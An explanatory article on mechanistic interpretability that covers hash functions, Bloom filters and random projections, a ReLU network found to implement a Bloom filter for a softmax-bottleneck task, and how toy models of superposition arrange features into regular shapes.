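# Hashing, random codes and classical algorithms learned by gradient descent

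## Hashes, random projections and what it means for a network to learn one

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets them by gradient descent. It measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't specify an algorithm for the network to learn. Even so, researchers who have taken small trained networks apart have found weights that resemble textbook computer science methods, such as a Bloom filter, a random projection, binary search, or a Fourier method for adding numbers on a clock face. This field of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

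Comparing a network to a textbook algorithm is appealing partly because the algorithm has a definition and often a formula for its errors. If a network has learned a Bloom filter, we can predict much about which mistakes it will make and how often, then test those predictions. The same precision makes such claims easy to get wrong, because a network can resemble an algorithm in its outputs or some of its weights but differ from it elsewhere.

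### Hash functions and Bloom filters

A hash function takes an item (a word, a web address, a number) and returns a code from a fixed range, such as a position between 1 and d. The same item always gets the same code. The codes of different items look randomly drawn, so two items seldom collide, meaning that they seldom get the same code.

A particular hash function is a fixed table, and so is a particular trained network. The randomness in hashing comes from picking the function at random from a family. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Hashing-Based Neural Nets* (Lin, Song and Yang, 2019) gives the usual exact definition, which applies to the whole family. A family with B possible codes is r-wise independent if, for any r different items and any r target codes, a function picked at random from the family gives the items exactly those codes with probability 1/B^r.

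Burton Bloom introduced the Bloom filter in 1970 to store a set in very little memory, and *Network Applications of Bloom Filters* (Broder and Mitzenmacher, 2004) sets out the mathematics. The filter has d bits, all initially off, and h hash functions.

- To insert an item, compute its h positions and switch those bits on. A bit that is already on stays on.
- To query an item, compute its h positions and look. If any of those bits is off, the answer is no. If all of them are on, the answer is yes.

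A query for a member always returns yes, because inserting the member switched on all h of its bits and no later insertion switches a bit off. Deleting an item by switching its bits off could break this guarantee, since another member may share some of them. A query for a non-member returns yes, a false positive, if the members together happen to have switched on all h of its bits.

How often does that happen? Say the filter holds k items. One hash of one item misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/d. Inserting everything takes hk hashes, so the bit is still off at the end with probability (1 − 1/d)^(hk), which is very close to e^(−hk/d). A non-member passes only if all h of its bits are on, which gives

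p ≈ (1 − e^(−hk/d))^h

Adding hashes has two opposing effects on the false-positive rate. Each extra hash is another chance to hit an off bit and reject the non-member, but it also fills the array faster. With eight bits per item, one hash gives a false-positive rate of about 12 percent, six give just over 2 percent, and twenty give about 18 percent, because about 92 percent of the array is then on. The best choice is h = (d/k) ln 2. At that setting half the bits are on, as *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) also derives, and the false-positive rate is (1/2)^h, or roughly 0.6185^(d/k), which falls exponentially as memory per item increases. *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a filter for ten million malicious web addresses. With three hashes and a tolerated false-positive rate of 10 percent, the filter takes 5.73 MiB, about five bits per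 address, which is far less than the addresses themselves would need.

A Bloom filter's memory use is also close to the minimum possible. Broder and Mitzenmacher show that any scheme that never misses a member and accepts at most a fraction ε of non-members needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per item. A Bloom filter needs 1.44 times that. The bound is also useful for judging a trained network, although the network's weights are real numbers, so it isn't obvious how many bits they hold.

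Two of the formula's assumptions matter for trained networks. First, it treats the h bits that a query checks as independent, which is nearly right for large arrays but wrong for tiny ones. With one item, two hashes and two bits, for instance, the true false-positive rate is 5/8, while multiplying the separate probabilities gives 9/16. Second, the standard guarantee, as *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (2019) states it, covers a non-member chosen independently of the hash functions. Someone who chooses queries knowing the hash functions can get any false-positive rate they like.

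### Random projection

A random projection multiplies a long vector by a random matrix to get a short one. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a width of order log n / ε² is enough to preserve all the distances between n points to within a relative error ε. This width doesn't depend on the points' original dimension. Squaring the number of points doubles it, and halving the error quadruples it.

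The result follows from a more general one that Lin and colleagues use. With probability at least 1 − δ, a suitable random matrix with s rows preserves every inner product within a q-dimensional subspace, up to an error of ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths, once s is of order (q + log 1/δ)/ε². The difference between two points spans a line, so q = 1 for each pair. There are about n²/2 pairs, so setting δ = 1/n² keeps the chance that any pair fails to at most a half, and one can draw another matrix if the first does not work. Since log 1/δ is then 2 log n, the required width s is of order log n / ε².

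The reason is that random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions points along axis 1, their inner product is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 256 coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/256, and the typical size of the inner product is √(1/256) = 1/16. It is equally likely to be positive or negative. About one pair in twenty thousand has an inner product beyond 1/4 in either direction, so among the 499,500 pairs formed by a thousand random directions, only around 25 overlap by that much.

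A hash function can supply the random matrix. *Compressing Neural Networks with the Hashing Trick* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) starts from feature hashing, which uses one hash to assign each coordinate of a long vector to one of a small number of buckets and a second hash to give it a sign of +1 or −1. Each bucket then sums its signed coordinates. Inner products are correct on average because a collision is as likely to add to the total as to subtract from it. Bloom filters and random projections are thus closely related, since both fit many items into a small space by letting them overlap, but a Bloom filter errs in only one direction, while a random projection can err in either.

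Locality-sensitive hashing gives nearby points the same code more often than distant ones, whereas hashing is usually meant to scatter items. A common method keeps only the signs of a random projection's outputs, so two vectors separated by a small angle agree on most of their bits.

### The parts of a network

The simplest network in the cases that follow has one layer of neurons. Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the input x, adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with 0. This gives ReLU(w_i·x + b_i), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons, Σ v_i ReLU(w_i·x + b_i). Without the ReLU, the network could only compute a linear function of x. The ReLU lets a neuron test whether several bits are all on. A neuron with weight 1 on each of h bits and bias −(h − 1) outputs 1 if all h bits are on and 0 otherwise, which is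 the check at the end of a Bloom filter query.

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep one vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it back, so x becomes x + F(x), and all later layers can read what was added. The updates come from MLPs and attention heads. An MLP is a layer of neurons much like the one above, applied at each position separately. An attention head moves information between positions. It forms a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token up to that point, turns the inner products of the query and keys into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted average of information from those tokens to the current position's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one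 score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives probabilities.

Interpretability researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the values that its neurons or residual stream take on a given input). When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/16, which gives a rough estimate of the resulting noise. If a vector in this space carries sixteen active features along random directions, projecting it onto the direction of a seventeenth, inactive feature gives noise of typical size √16/16 = 1/4 where the true answer is 0. A ReLU with a suitable bias can remove most of that noise. With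 a couple of hundred active features, the noise is nearly as large as the signal, and the scheme stops working.

### Where the randomness comes from

People combine neural networks with hashing in three ways, and in only one of them does training produce the hash.

Often the designer supplies the hash, and gradient descent learns only what to store at the addresses. HashedNets, introduced by Chen and colleagues, are a simple example. Each layer has a large "virtual" weight matrix but stores only a short list of real weights. A fixed hash of the row and column numbers determines which real weight each connection uses, so that V_ij = w_h(i,j), times a hashed sign. In one illustration from the paper, 24 connections share six stored weights. Training is the same as usual, except that the gradient for a stored weight is the signed sum of the gradients of all the connections that share it. At 1/64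 of the original size, a HashedNet with one hidden layer misclassified 2.79 percent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set, against 6.28 percent for an ordinary network with equally many stored weights. But with three hidden layers at the same compression, the HashedNet was worse than the ordinary network at distinguishing convex shapes from others, with an error rate of 5.67 percent against 4.28. When the virtual matrix was no bigger than the real one, hashing only made results worse, because it caused collisions without any benefit.

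In another example, Lin and colleagues build sketched networks by putting a fixed random matrix S in front of the trained weights. They prove that, for inputs from a low-dimensional subspace, some choice of weights behind S brings the output within ε of the original network's. Similarly, hashed grid encodings in computer graphics use a fixed hash to map the corners of a three-dimensional grid to rows of a table, and training sets the values in those rows.

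Since 2026 this design has also appeared in large language models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced a module called Engram, which takes the last two or three tokens (an n-gram), runs them through several fixed hash functions, and fetches one row from a separate table for each hash. There are far more possible n-grams than rows, so collisions are certain. Using several hashes helps for the same reason it does in a Bloom filter, because two n-grams that share a row in one table will probably not share one in another. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) gives the general form of such memories as h′ = h + R(h, e), where h is the model's current hidden state, e the rows that the hashes picked out, and R a model-specific readout.

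DeepSeek (2026) put 196 billion parameters into these tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, alongside 552 billion in the rest of the network. The model uses eight hash functions for each n-gram length from two to four, with about 16 million rows behind each hash. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set the tables to zero in *Let the Gate Decide*, the model lost 36.8 of its roughly 52 points on PopQA, a test of facts about little-known people and works. Its answers were still well formed, but they were wrong. The model learned a lot here through gradient descent, including when to use the memory. A learned gate scales each retrieved row, and in the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" its value was 0.035 on "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". But the tokens alone determine which row the model reads, and training doesn't change the addresses, so none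 of this is evidence that networks learn to hash.

Training itself can put a random code in the weights, without anyone writing a hash function. The starting weights are random and the examples usually come in random order, and some of that randomness can survive as an arbitrary but fixed pattern of which neurons each item excites. The trained network is deterministic, but retraining it from different starting weights gives each item a different code, while the statistics of the codes stay about the same. For example, a small ReLU network trained to recognise the members of a fixed set ends up with weights close to a Bloom filter.

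The formal definition of a hash applies to families of functions, so it cannot settle whether such a pattern in a single network is a hash. But one can test whether the codes of different items overlap about as often as independent draws would, and whether the rest of the network uses the codes as the algorithm would. Non-members that appeared in training do not meet the independence condition on the Bloom filter's guarantee, because gradient descent adjusted the weights to reject them. A trained network may therefore make fewer mistakes on them than the formula predicts. Non-members that were not in the training data are a fairer comparison, if the task leaves any.

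Finally, a network can take a random seed as input, with fresh random bits every time it runs. Like a randomised algorithm, it may then answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its weights need not look random, but it has to learn during training how to use the bits.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to support the claim that a network has learned a given algorithm. One is matching behaviour. Errors are more informative than successes here, because many methods produce the same right answers. A network that works as a Bloom filter should never miss a member, and its false positives should increase with the number of stored items according to the filter's formula. Another kind of evidence is structure in the weights. Researchers look for the h strong connections per item that the filter would need, and check whether they seem to be scattered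 at random.

Interventions go further by changing an activation or a weight and comparing the result with what the explanation predicts. If a neuron acts as a bit, silencing it should make the network reject the members that hash to that bit while still accepting the others. In the remaining kind, the researcher hand-codes the weights from the proposed algorithm, without training, and checks whether that network performs as well as the trained one. If it does, the algorithm can account for the performance at that size, though the trained network may still work differently.

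## A ReLU network that learns something close to a Bloom filter

In 2026 Alex Gibson trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer to take a handful of tokens, combined in a single vector, and give each of them the same probability. He described the result in the LessWrong post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*. The network assigned each token a random-looking set of neurons. When it failed, it accepted a token that wasn't in the input, much as a Bloom filter does.

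The trained weights store the hash codes rather than a set of tokens, because the set changes with every input. The network uses these codes to fill a new filter each time it runs.

### The softmax bottleneck

The task comes from a puzzle about language models. The vocabulary size V is usually far larger than the residual stream width d, yet a single matrix computes all V logits from the final vector. The smallest GPT-2, for instance, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. If r is the final vector for some context and w_x is the matrix row for token x, the logit of x is the inner product r·w_x. In general, the d numbers in r can't control all V probabilities.

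*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gives the exact condition. Let A be the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. The model's logits form a matrix of the same shape, but this matrix is the product of one with d columns and one with d rows, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row doesn't change the probabilities, so the logit matrix can still give the correct probabilities if its rank is one less than A's, but not if it is lower than that. If d < rank(A) − 1, the model therefore gets the distribution wrong in at least one context, however good its other layers are. The paper hypothesizes that A has such a high rank for natural language, but doesn't prove it.

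This theorem doesn't specify how large the error is or which tokens it affects. A model could be accurate on the few likely tokens and make all its errors on the thousands of unlikely ones. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove bounds for this case. They find that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of top tokens, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support this. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained output matrix can specify, so the bottleneck still exists, but it may matter much less than it seemed to.

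The proof starts with a set T of k tokens and a final vector that gives each of them the same logit, say 1. This condition is k equations in d unknowns, which have many solutions when k is smaller than d. The proof uses the shortest solution, which is a combination of the k tokens' own output rows. If the rows are random unit vectors, the logits of tokens outside T are then scattered around 0 with a typical size of about √(k/(d − k)). For d = 256 and k = 10 this is 0.2, so an outside token's logit would have to be five standard deviations above 0 to reach 1. Multiplying the vector by a large constant then moves nearly all the probability onto T.

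So a suitable final vector exists, but computing it means inverting a different k × k matrix of inner products for every set of tokens. Gibson doesn't think it's plausible that trained networks do this, and he notes that the paper doesn't claim they do. He built a toy task to see what a small network would do instead.

### The task

For each training example, Gibson drew k distinct tokens at random and gave each a random positive coefficient a_i. The input is the weighted sum Σ a_i e_i, where e_i is the learned embedding of token i. One MLP layer updates this vector as in a transformer, and a matrix maps the result to logits. The target distribution puts probability 1/k on each of the k tokens and 0 on the rest.

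The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the network's distribution q is from the target. Here it equals −log k − (1/k) Σ log q_i, where the sum runs over the k tokens. It is zero only when each of these tokens has probability 1/k.

Because the coefficients vary, the network must detect which tokens are present and discard how strongly each one is present. Gibson chose this task with a harder problem in mind, which is to give the k tokens any desired distribution. A network that can produce the uniform distribution without error can scale up those logits until all other tokens have negligible probability. A separate mechanism running in parallel then only has to adjust the k tokens relative to one another, and Gibson argues that the width it needs doesn't depend on the vocabulary size. He also trained a network directly on the harder problem and reports that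 its hidden layer was identical to the one for the uniform task.

### A Bloom filter in a ReLU layer

Gibson's hypothesis about the trained network is a set of weights that one could write down by hand.

1. Give each token i a random set S_i of h positions out of d. Its embedding e_i has a 1 at each of those positions and a 0 everywhere else.
2. Add up the input. Position j then holds the sum of the coefficients of all the input tokens whose sets contain j. Let U be the union of the input tokens' sets. Outside U every position holds 0. Inside U every position holds at least the smallest coefficient, and we can choose units in which that is never below 1.
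3. Clamp each position with one neuron. The neuron reads x_j, has a bias of −1 and has an output weight of −1, so it subtracts ReLU(x_j − 1) from position j. Since x_j − ReLU(x_j − 1) is the smaller of x_j and 1, the residual stream now holds 1 at every position in U and 0 elsewhere.
4. Read out the logits with the same codes. The output row of token i is β times e_i, for some constant β, so the logit of token i is β|S_i ∩ U|, or β times the number of its positions that are on.

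Suppose that two input tokens with coefficients 1.5 and 2 share a position. The position's value starts at 3.5 and the neuron subtracts 2.5, leaving 1, the same value as if only one token had used the position. Similarly, switching on a bit that is already on leaves it on. The clamp works only if the coefficients stay away from zero, because a position used only by a token with coefficient 0.3 would remain at 0.3 instead of 1.

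All of an input token's positions are in U, so all k input tokens have a logit of exactly βh. Any other token has a lower logit unless all its positions also happen to be in U, in which case its logit is βh too. This is a Bloom filter's false positive, and the standard formula gives its probability. No neuron has to check whether all h bits are on, because the softmax (the step that turns logits into probabilities) divides a token's probability, relative to an input token's, by e^β for each of its positions outside U.

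A false positive adds little to the loss. The extra token ties with the k set members, so k + 1 tokens share the probability. With k = 10, each member's probability drops from 0.1 to about 0.091, and the loss on that example is log(11/10), about 0.095.

### A worked example

The sizes here are illustrative and are not those of Gibson's network. Take d = 256 positions and k = 10 input tokens. The best number of positions per token is (256/10) ln 2 ≈ 17.7, so let h = 18. The ten tokens together make 180 choices of position, which leaves a share of 1 − e^(−180/256) ≈ 0.505 of the positions on. A given token outside the input is a false positive with probability

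p ≈ 0.505^18 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁶

In a vocabulary of 10,000 this comes to about 0.05 false positives per set of ten, so about one set in twenty has one. The formula allows a token to pick the same position twice, while the construction gives each token 18 different positions. This makes the union slightly larger, about 132 positions instead of the formula's 129, but 18 different positions are also less likely to all fall inside the union, so the two effects nearly cancel.

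Near misses, which have 17 of their 18 positions on, are about 18 times as common as false positives, so sets have nearly one on average. With β = 5, each near miss gets e⁻⁵, or 0.7 percent, of a member's probability. A larger β makes this share negligible, but false positives get the same probability as members at any β.

The same filter accepts about 0.4 extra tokens per set when given 12 tokens, and between four and five when given 15. Performance worsens steadily as the number of tokens rises, so ten is not a hard limit.

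With the best h, the expected number of false positives per set is V × 0.6185^(d/k). To keep this below some small number δ, the network needs a width of

d ≈ 2.08 k ln(V/δ)

For ten tokens, reducing the false-positive rate a thousandfold takes 144 more positions, whatever the starting rate. Keeping the expected number of false positives the same with a vocabulary a hundred times larger takes 96 more. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 squares the false-positive probability, to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The number of tokens, k, affects the required width most, since doubling k doubles the width.

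Gibson contrasts this with Johnson-Lindenstrauss-style superposition, where the error falls only as a power of the width. Suppose the embeddings are random unit vectors, every coefficient is 1, and the network reads each logit as an inner product with no clamp in between. An input token scores 1 plus noise and any other token scores only noise, of typical size √(k/d), or 0.2 in our example. The softmax makes this worse because the network has to multiply the scores by about 12 for the input tokens to outweigh 10,000 others (the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2). The noise in the input tokens' own scores then grows to more than 2 logits, so one input token typically ends up with several times the probability of another. Unequal coefficients would add to this variation, because a linear readout passes them through to the logits.

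Part of the contrast comes from how we measure error. If we accept a token when its random-projection score is above 1/2, the chance of a false positive also falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−d/8k), compared with e^(−0.48d/k) for the Bloom filter. Reaching 0.05 false positives in 10,000 would then take about 780 dimensions, where the filter needs 256, and the threshold would sometimes reject true members as well. The filter has another advantage in this architecture because its clamp needs one neuron per position, placed before the readout, while a threshold on every token's score needs one neuron per token, placed after the readout.

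### What the trained network does

Gibson found the parts of this construction one after another in the network he had trained.

The learned input weights, one for each pair of token and hidden neuron, fall into two well-separated clusters. A token's hash can be read as the set of neurons for which it has large positive weights, and Gibson judges that these hashes look completely random. The output weights from neurons back to tokens also form two clusters, one of them negative, and the negative entries lie exactly where the large positive entries lie in the transposed input matrix. This matches the construction, in which each neuron subtracts an excess from a position and the subtraction has to reach the tokens that use that position.

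The clamping is visible in the activations. Gibson used the input weights to convert the residual stream into one number per hidden neuron, before and after the MLP's update. Before the update, the numbers for neurons in the union are clearly separate from the rest but vary widely, forming clusters that seem to correspond to how many input tokens share the neuron. After the update, they lie in a fairly narrow range. Neurons inside and outside the union separated in this way on every input Gibson tried, though he has not proved that they always do.

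The network's errors also resemble a Bloom filter's. Gibson tested it on many random sets of tokens and measured the total probability it gave to the correct ones. The results formed two separate groups. In the larger group, the input tokens received nearly all the probability, split almost evenly among them. The total was clearly lower in the smaller group. He counted the results in the smaller group as failures and examined one at random. One token that wasn't in the input had about the same probability as those that were, so the output alone didn't show which token was wrong. The union of the input tokens' hashes completely covered the extra token's hash.

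The same example contained several near misses, each with all but one of its positions covered. They received similar probabilities, well below a member's, and Gibson saw similar values for near misses on other sets. This suggests that the logit depends on the number of covered positions and on little else, as in the construction. He also searched a series of token sets for a token that got a high probability without complete coverage, and found none. When given more input tokens than it had trained on, the network still spread the probability evenly among them.

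Large unions cause both false positives and near misses, so it makes sense that one set should produce a false positive and several near misses together. In the worked example, the union covers 132 positions on average and usually varies by about four, but a token outside the input is three and a half times as likely to fit inside a union of 141 as inside one of 132. A union is large when the input tokens' hashes don't overlap. Overlap between the members therefore helps on any single input, although it is still harmful across the whole vocabulary. Gibson points out that this benefit is the opposite of the usual view, in which overlap between features is interference that networks should avoid.

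Gibson checked that tokens with a high probability were covered, but he doesn't report whether every covered token got a high probability. He also doesn't compare the measured failure rate with the rate the Bloom filter formula would give for the network's width and hash size. He lists as an open question how many positions per token the network learns to use, and how this relates to the theoretical optimum of half the bits being on. His evidence comes from inspecting weights and activations, and he doesn't describe any intervention.

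Gibson also discusses a gap in his analysis. The large input weights differ in size, while the construction uses a single value. This matters little for the clamp, which only requires each neuron to fire exactly when it belongs to the union, but it does matter for the output, where a difference of 0.1 between two logits makes one token about 10 percent more probable than the other. When Gibson added up the output contributions from each token's own hash positions, the totals were roughly equal across tokens, but they varied too much to explain how even the real output is. Something else must reduce the differences. He suspects that the small weights outside the hash contribute, but he hasn't worked out how. The analysis can still explain why false positives are rare, because the step in logits between a complete match and a single miss is larger than this variation.

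Gibson says he is satisfied that the network implements a Bloom filter, and asks whether anyone can prove it. He does not claim that language models use Bloom filters, writing that "there is no evidence for this", but he no longer finds it surprising that a model as narrow as GPT-2 can produce accurate distributions over so many tokens.

### Are the learned codes random or better than random?

A Bloom filter uses random hashes because nobody knows in advance which items it will store. Gradient descent adjusts the codes of all the tokens together throughout training, so it could arrange them to collide less often than random codes do, even if they look random.

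Counting the positions that each pair of tokens shares would test whether the trained codes are better than random ones. In the worked example, two random sets of 18 positions out of 256 share 1.27 positions on average. About a quarter of pairs share none, and roughly one pair in 1,800 shares six or more. If the trained codes had a narrower spread, with fewer heavy overlaps, training would have improved on chance. A second test is to count how many tokens use each neuron. With 10,000 tokens, random codes put about 703 on each neuron, with a standard deviation of about 26. Uneven loads raise the false-positive rate, because more tokens use the busy neurons and those neurons are on more often. Loads that were all very close to 703 would therefore be a sign of optimisation.

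Gibson doesn't report either count for his network, and no one else seems to have published one. The nearest result comes from a network trained on a different task at about the same time. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs using only 50 hidden neurons. Each input was zero 98 percent of the time. Trained on the usual mean squared error, the network computed half of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest. When they switched to the mean fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, the network learned to compute all 100 about equally well.

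It did so with two-valued codes. Each input strongly excites five to seven neurons, with weights around 0.34, and has slightly negative weights, around −0.02, to the rest. The codes are clearly more regular than chance, since every neuron takes part in 10 to 12 of them. If each connection had been strong or weak independently at random, neurons would typically have deviated from the average of 11 by about 3, and among 50 neurons some would have had as few as four or five strong inputs and others as many as 17 or 18.

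To find out whether the regularity matters, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built networks by hand. Each used a designed code and three adjustable numbers: one weight for connections in the code, one for connections outside it, and a scale for the output. With random codes of five neurons per input, the loss was 1.90 times that of the trained network. With balanced codes, which put the same number of inputs on every neuron, it was 1.67 times. They then repeatedly swapped connections between inputs, keeping each swap unless it raised the sum of the squared overlaps. This reduced the loss to 1.36 times the trained network's for the random codes and 1.12 times for the balanced ones. The trained network's own code, in the same three-number form, gave 1.13 times. So the learned code performs about as well as the best designed one and much better than a random one, and the exact arrangement of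 connections doesn't seem to matter as long as the overlaps are low and even.

This result may not carry over to Gibson's network, because random codes leave much less room for improvement when the vocabulary is large. Subtracting h/d from every entry of every code makes each code sum to zero. The inner product of two such codes is their overlap minus h²/d, the average overlap of random sets, and all the codes lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. V vectors can't all be perpendicular in so small a space, so their average squared inner product has a minimum above zero. As a result, the best possible code has (V − d + 1)/(V − 1) times the squared spread in overlaps of a random code. For 100 inputs and 50 neurons this ratio is 0.52, so a careful arrangement can remove almost half of the squared spread. For 10,000 tokens and 256 neurons it is 0.97. Random codes are then close to the best possible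 by this measure, and training could improve only the rare heavy overlaps and the balance between neurons.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proposes a diagnostic for trained codes that have more items than dimensions, and applies it to networks like the one Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied. It treats their network as a case of linear readout, which is a fair description. The network has to output the size of each input, so it can't clamp its activations to 0 or 1 as a Bloom filter does. The network instead limits leakage between overlapping codes by shrinking every output to about 0.81 of its correct value.

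The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim isn't a Bloom filter, but its input weights also fall into two clusters and its output matrix closely resembles the transposed input matrix. In an intervention that Gibson didn't try, they placed the hidden activations produced by one input on the neurons of another input with a code of the same length, and the largest output switched to the second input in every case. Binary codes of this kind can therefore identify items in a network that never computes a union. The stronger evidence for a Bloom filter in Gibson's network is the negative sign of the matching output weights, the clamping of the activations, and false positives that register as full members.

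Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see almost the same gaps in the explanations of both networks. In each, the strong weights vary in size for reasons nobody fully understands, and the trained network does better than any designed one. In their own network, neurons that serve more inputs have smaller weights, which explains about 67 percent of the variance. But when they fitted the weights of a designed code in which every neuron served the same number of inputs, the weights varied nearly as much.

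The most direct test of Gibson's codes would need only his network's table of which neurons belong to which token. One could draw many random sets of k tokens, count how many outside tokens the union of each set's neurons covers, and repeat the count with random codes of the same lengths. Unlike pairwise overlaps, this count takes all k members into account at once. Because it uses the hash sizes the network learned, it would also give the false-positive rate to compare with the one Gibson measured.

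## Random projections: when training produces them and when it produces order

Training gave the tokens in Gibson's network random-looking codes. A random projection would also work for two other tasks, but training gives very different results on each. Small models that represent many features in a few dimensions arrange them in regular shapes such as pentagons. Odour-classifying networks modelled on the fruit fly's olfactory system develop sparse connections in which researchers have found no pattern.

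### Packing features into too few dimensions

The pentagons come from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic. Their model receives a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. A matrix W with only m rows compresses the list to h = Wx. The transpose of the same matrix expands it again, and the output is

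x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a list of biases. The loss is the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenters choose. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction that represents feature i. When feature i has the value x_i, it adds (W_i·W_j)x_i to the output for feature j, so any overlap between the two directions causes interference.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension, so W is a pair of numbers. W = (1, 0) keeps the first feature and drops the second. W = (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions. If only the first feature is active, the second model outputs ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both correct. It makes an error only when both features are active, in which case it outputs their difference for the larger one and 0 for the smaller. Without the ReLU, it would output −x₁ for the inactive feature, and its total error would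 be twice that of W = (1, 0).

Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. Storing both gives an average squared error of p²/3. Dropping one gives p/3 − p²/4, if the bias fills in that feature's average value. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, storing both gives about a nineteenth of the error of dropping one.

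Elhage and colleagues trained models on this case while varying the sparsity and importance of the second feature. The models switched abruptly between dropping the second feature, storing it opposite the first, and giving it the whole dimension. When the features were always active, a larger model with 20 features and five dimensions kept the five most important features and ignored the rest, as a model without the ReLU does. As the features became sparser, the model stored more of them, starting with the less important ones.

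The regular shapes appeared when they trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature had to itself, they calculated

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The scores could have taken any value in between, but they clustered at a few fractions. The corners of a pentagon share two dimensions among five features and score 2/5. Triangles score 2/3, tetrahedra 3/4, and square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions) 3/8. Different shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that this geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

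### Why small models prefer order

The first half of the model is the same as in compressed sensing, which recovers a list of n numbers from m linear measurements when only k of the numbers are non-zero. A random measurement matrix works with high probability once m is some constant times k log(n/k). Recovery normally involves searching for a sparse list that fits each new set of measurements. The toy model has only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU for this step, so it tolerates less interference.

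Random matrices are useful in compressed sensing because one matrix has to work for every sparse input, which is hard to prove for a designed matrix. Gradient descent only has to lower the average error on inputs from one known distribution, so in a few dimensions a trained matrix can be much better than a random one.

When five features share a plane, with one active at value 1 and no biases, random directions give each of the other four outputs an average squared error of 1/4 after the ReLU, for a total of 1. In a pentagon, the active feature has an overlap of 0.31 with the two nearest features and −0.81 with the two furthest. The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, leaving a total squared error of 0.19, which a small negative bias reduces further. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps entirely, and opposite pairs reach that limit, which may be why the models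 used pairs over a wide range of sparsities.

When only one feature is active, minimising the interference resembles the Thomson problem of finding how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere. Its solutions are symmetrical partly because the charges are all the same, as the features were in these experiments. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features rarer, the pentagon they formed stretched. Once that feature was rare enough, the model dropped it and the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite features.

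Their choice of runs also made the results look more orderly. Gradient descent had trouble finding the best arrangement in two dimensions, so they fitted each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. For a later model with five ReLU neurons in the middle, they trained 1,000 copies at each setting and showed the best, although they say typical solutions were often similar.

### Thousands of features

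As with token codes for a large vocabulary, an ordered arrangement improves less on a random one when features greatly outnumber dimensions. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the best arrangement of n directions lowers it to (n − m)/(n − 1) of that value. This ratio is 0.75 for the pentagon (five directions in two dimensions), 0.93 for 400 features in 30 dimensions, and 0.985 for the 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2.

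In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used this geometry to explain why wider language models have a lower loss. They trained a version of the toy model with 10,240 features, some more frequent than others, and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They changed the optimiser to control the amount of superposition. One setting shrinks the feature vectors, so the model drops most features. The other pulls every vector towards length 1, so the model represents all the features.

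When the model dropped features, its loss depended on the data, because it was roughly proportional to how often those features occurred. When the model represented every feature, its loss fell roughly as 1/m for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. Most of the error then came from overlaps between features, and the average squared overlap among the more frequent features was also close to 1/m.

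Random vectors and the best possible arrangement have nearly the same average squared overlap, about 1/m, so the spread in the sizes of the overlaps is a better guide to whether vectors are random. Between random vectors, the size of the overlap averages about 0.80/√m, with a standard deviation of about 0.60/√m. In a perfectly even arrangement every overlap has the same size, so the standard deviation is zero. In smaller toy models with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that training mostly made the overlaps among strongly represented features much more even than those between random vectors, particularly when the features were about equally common. When the frequencies were very unequal, the spread could be larger than for random vectors, probably because common features got more room.

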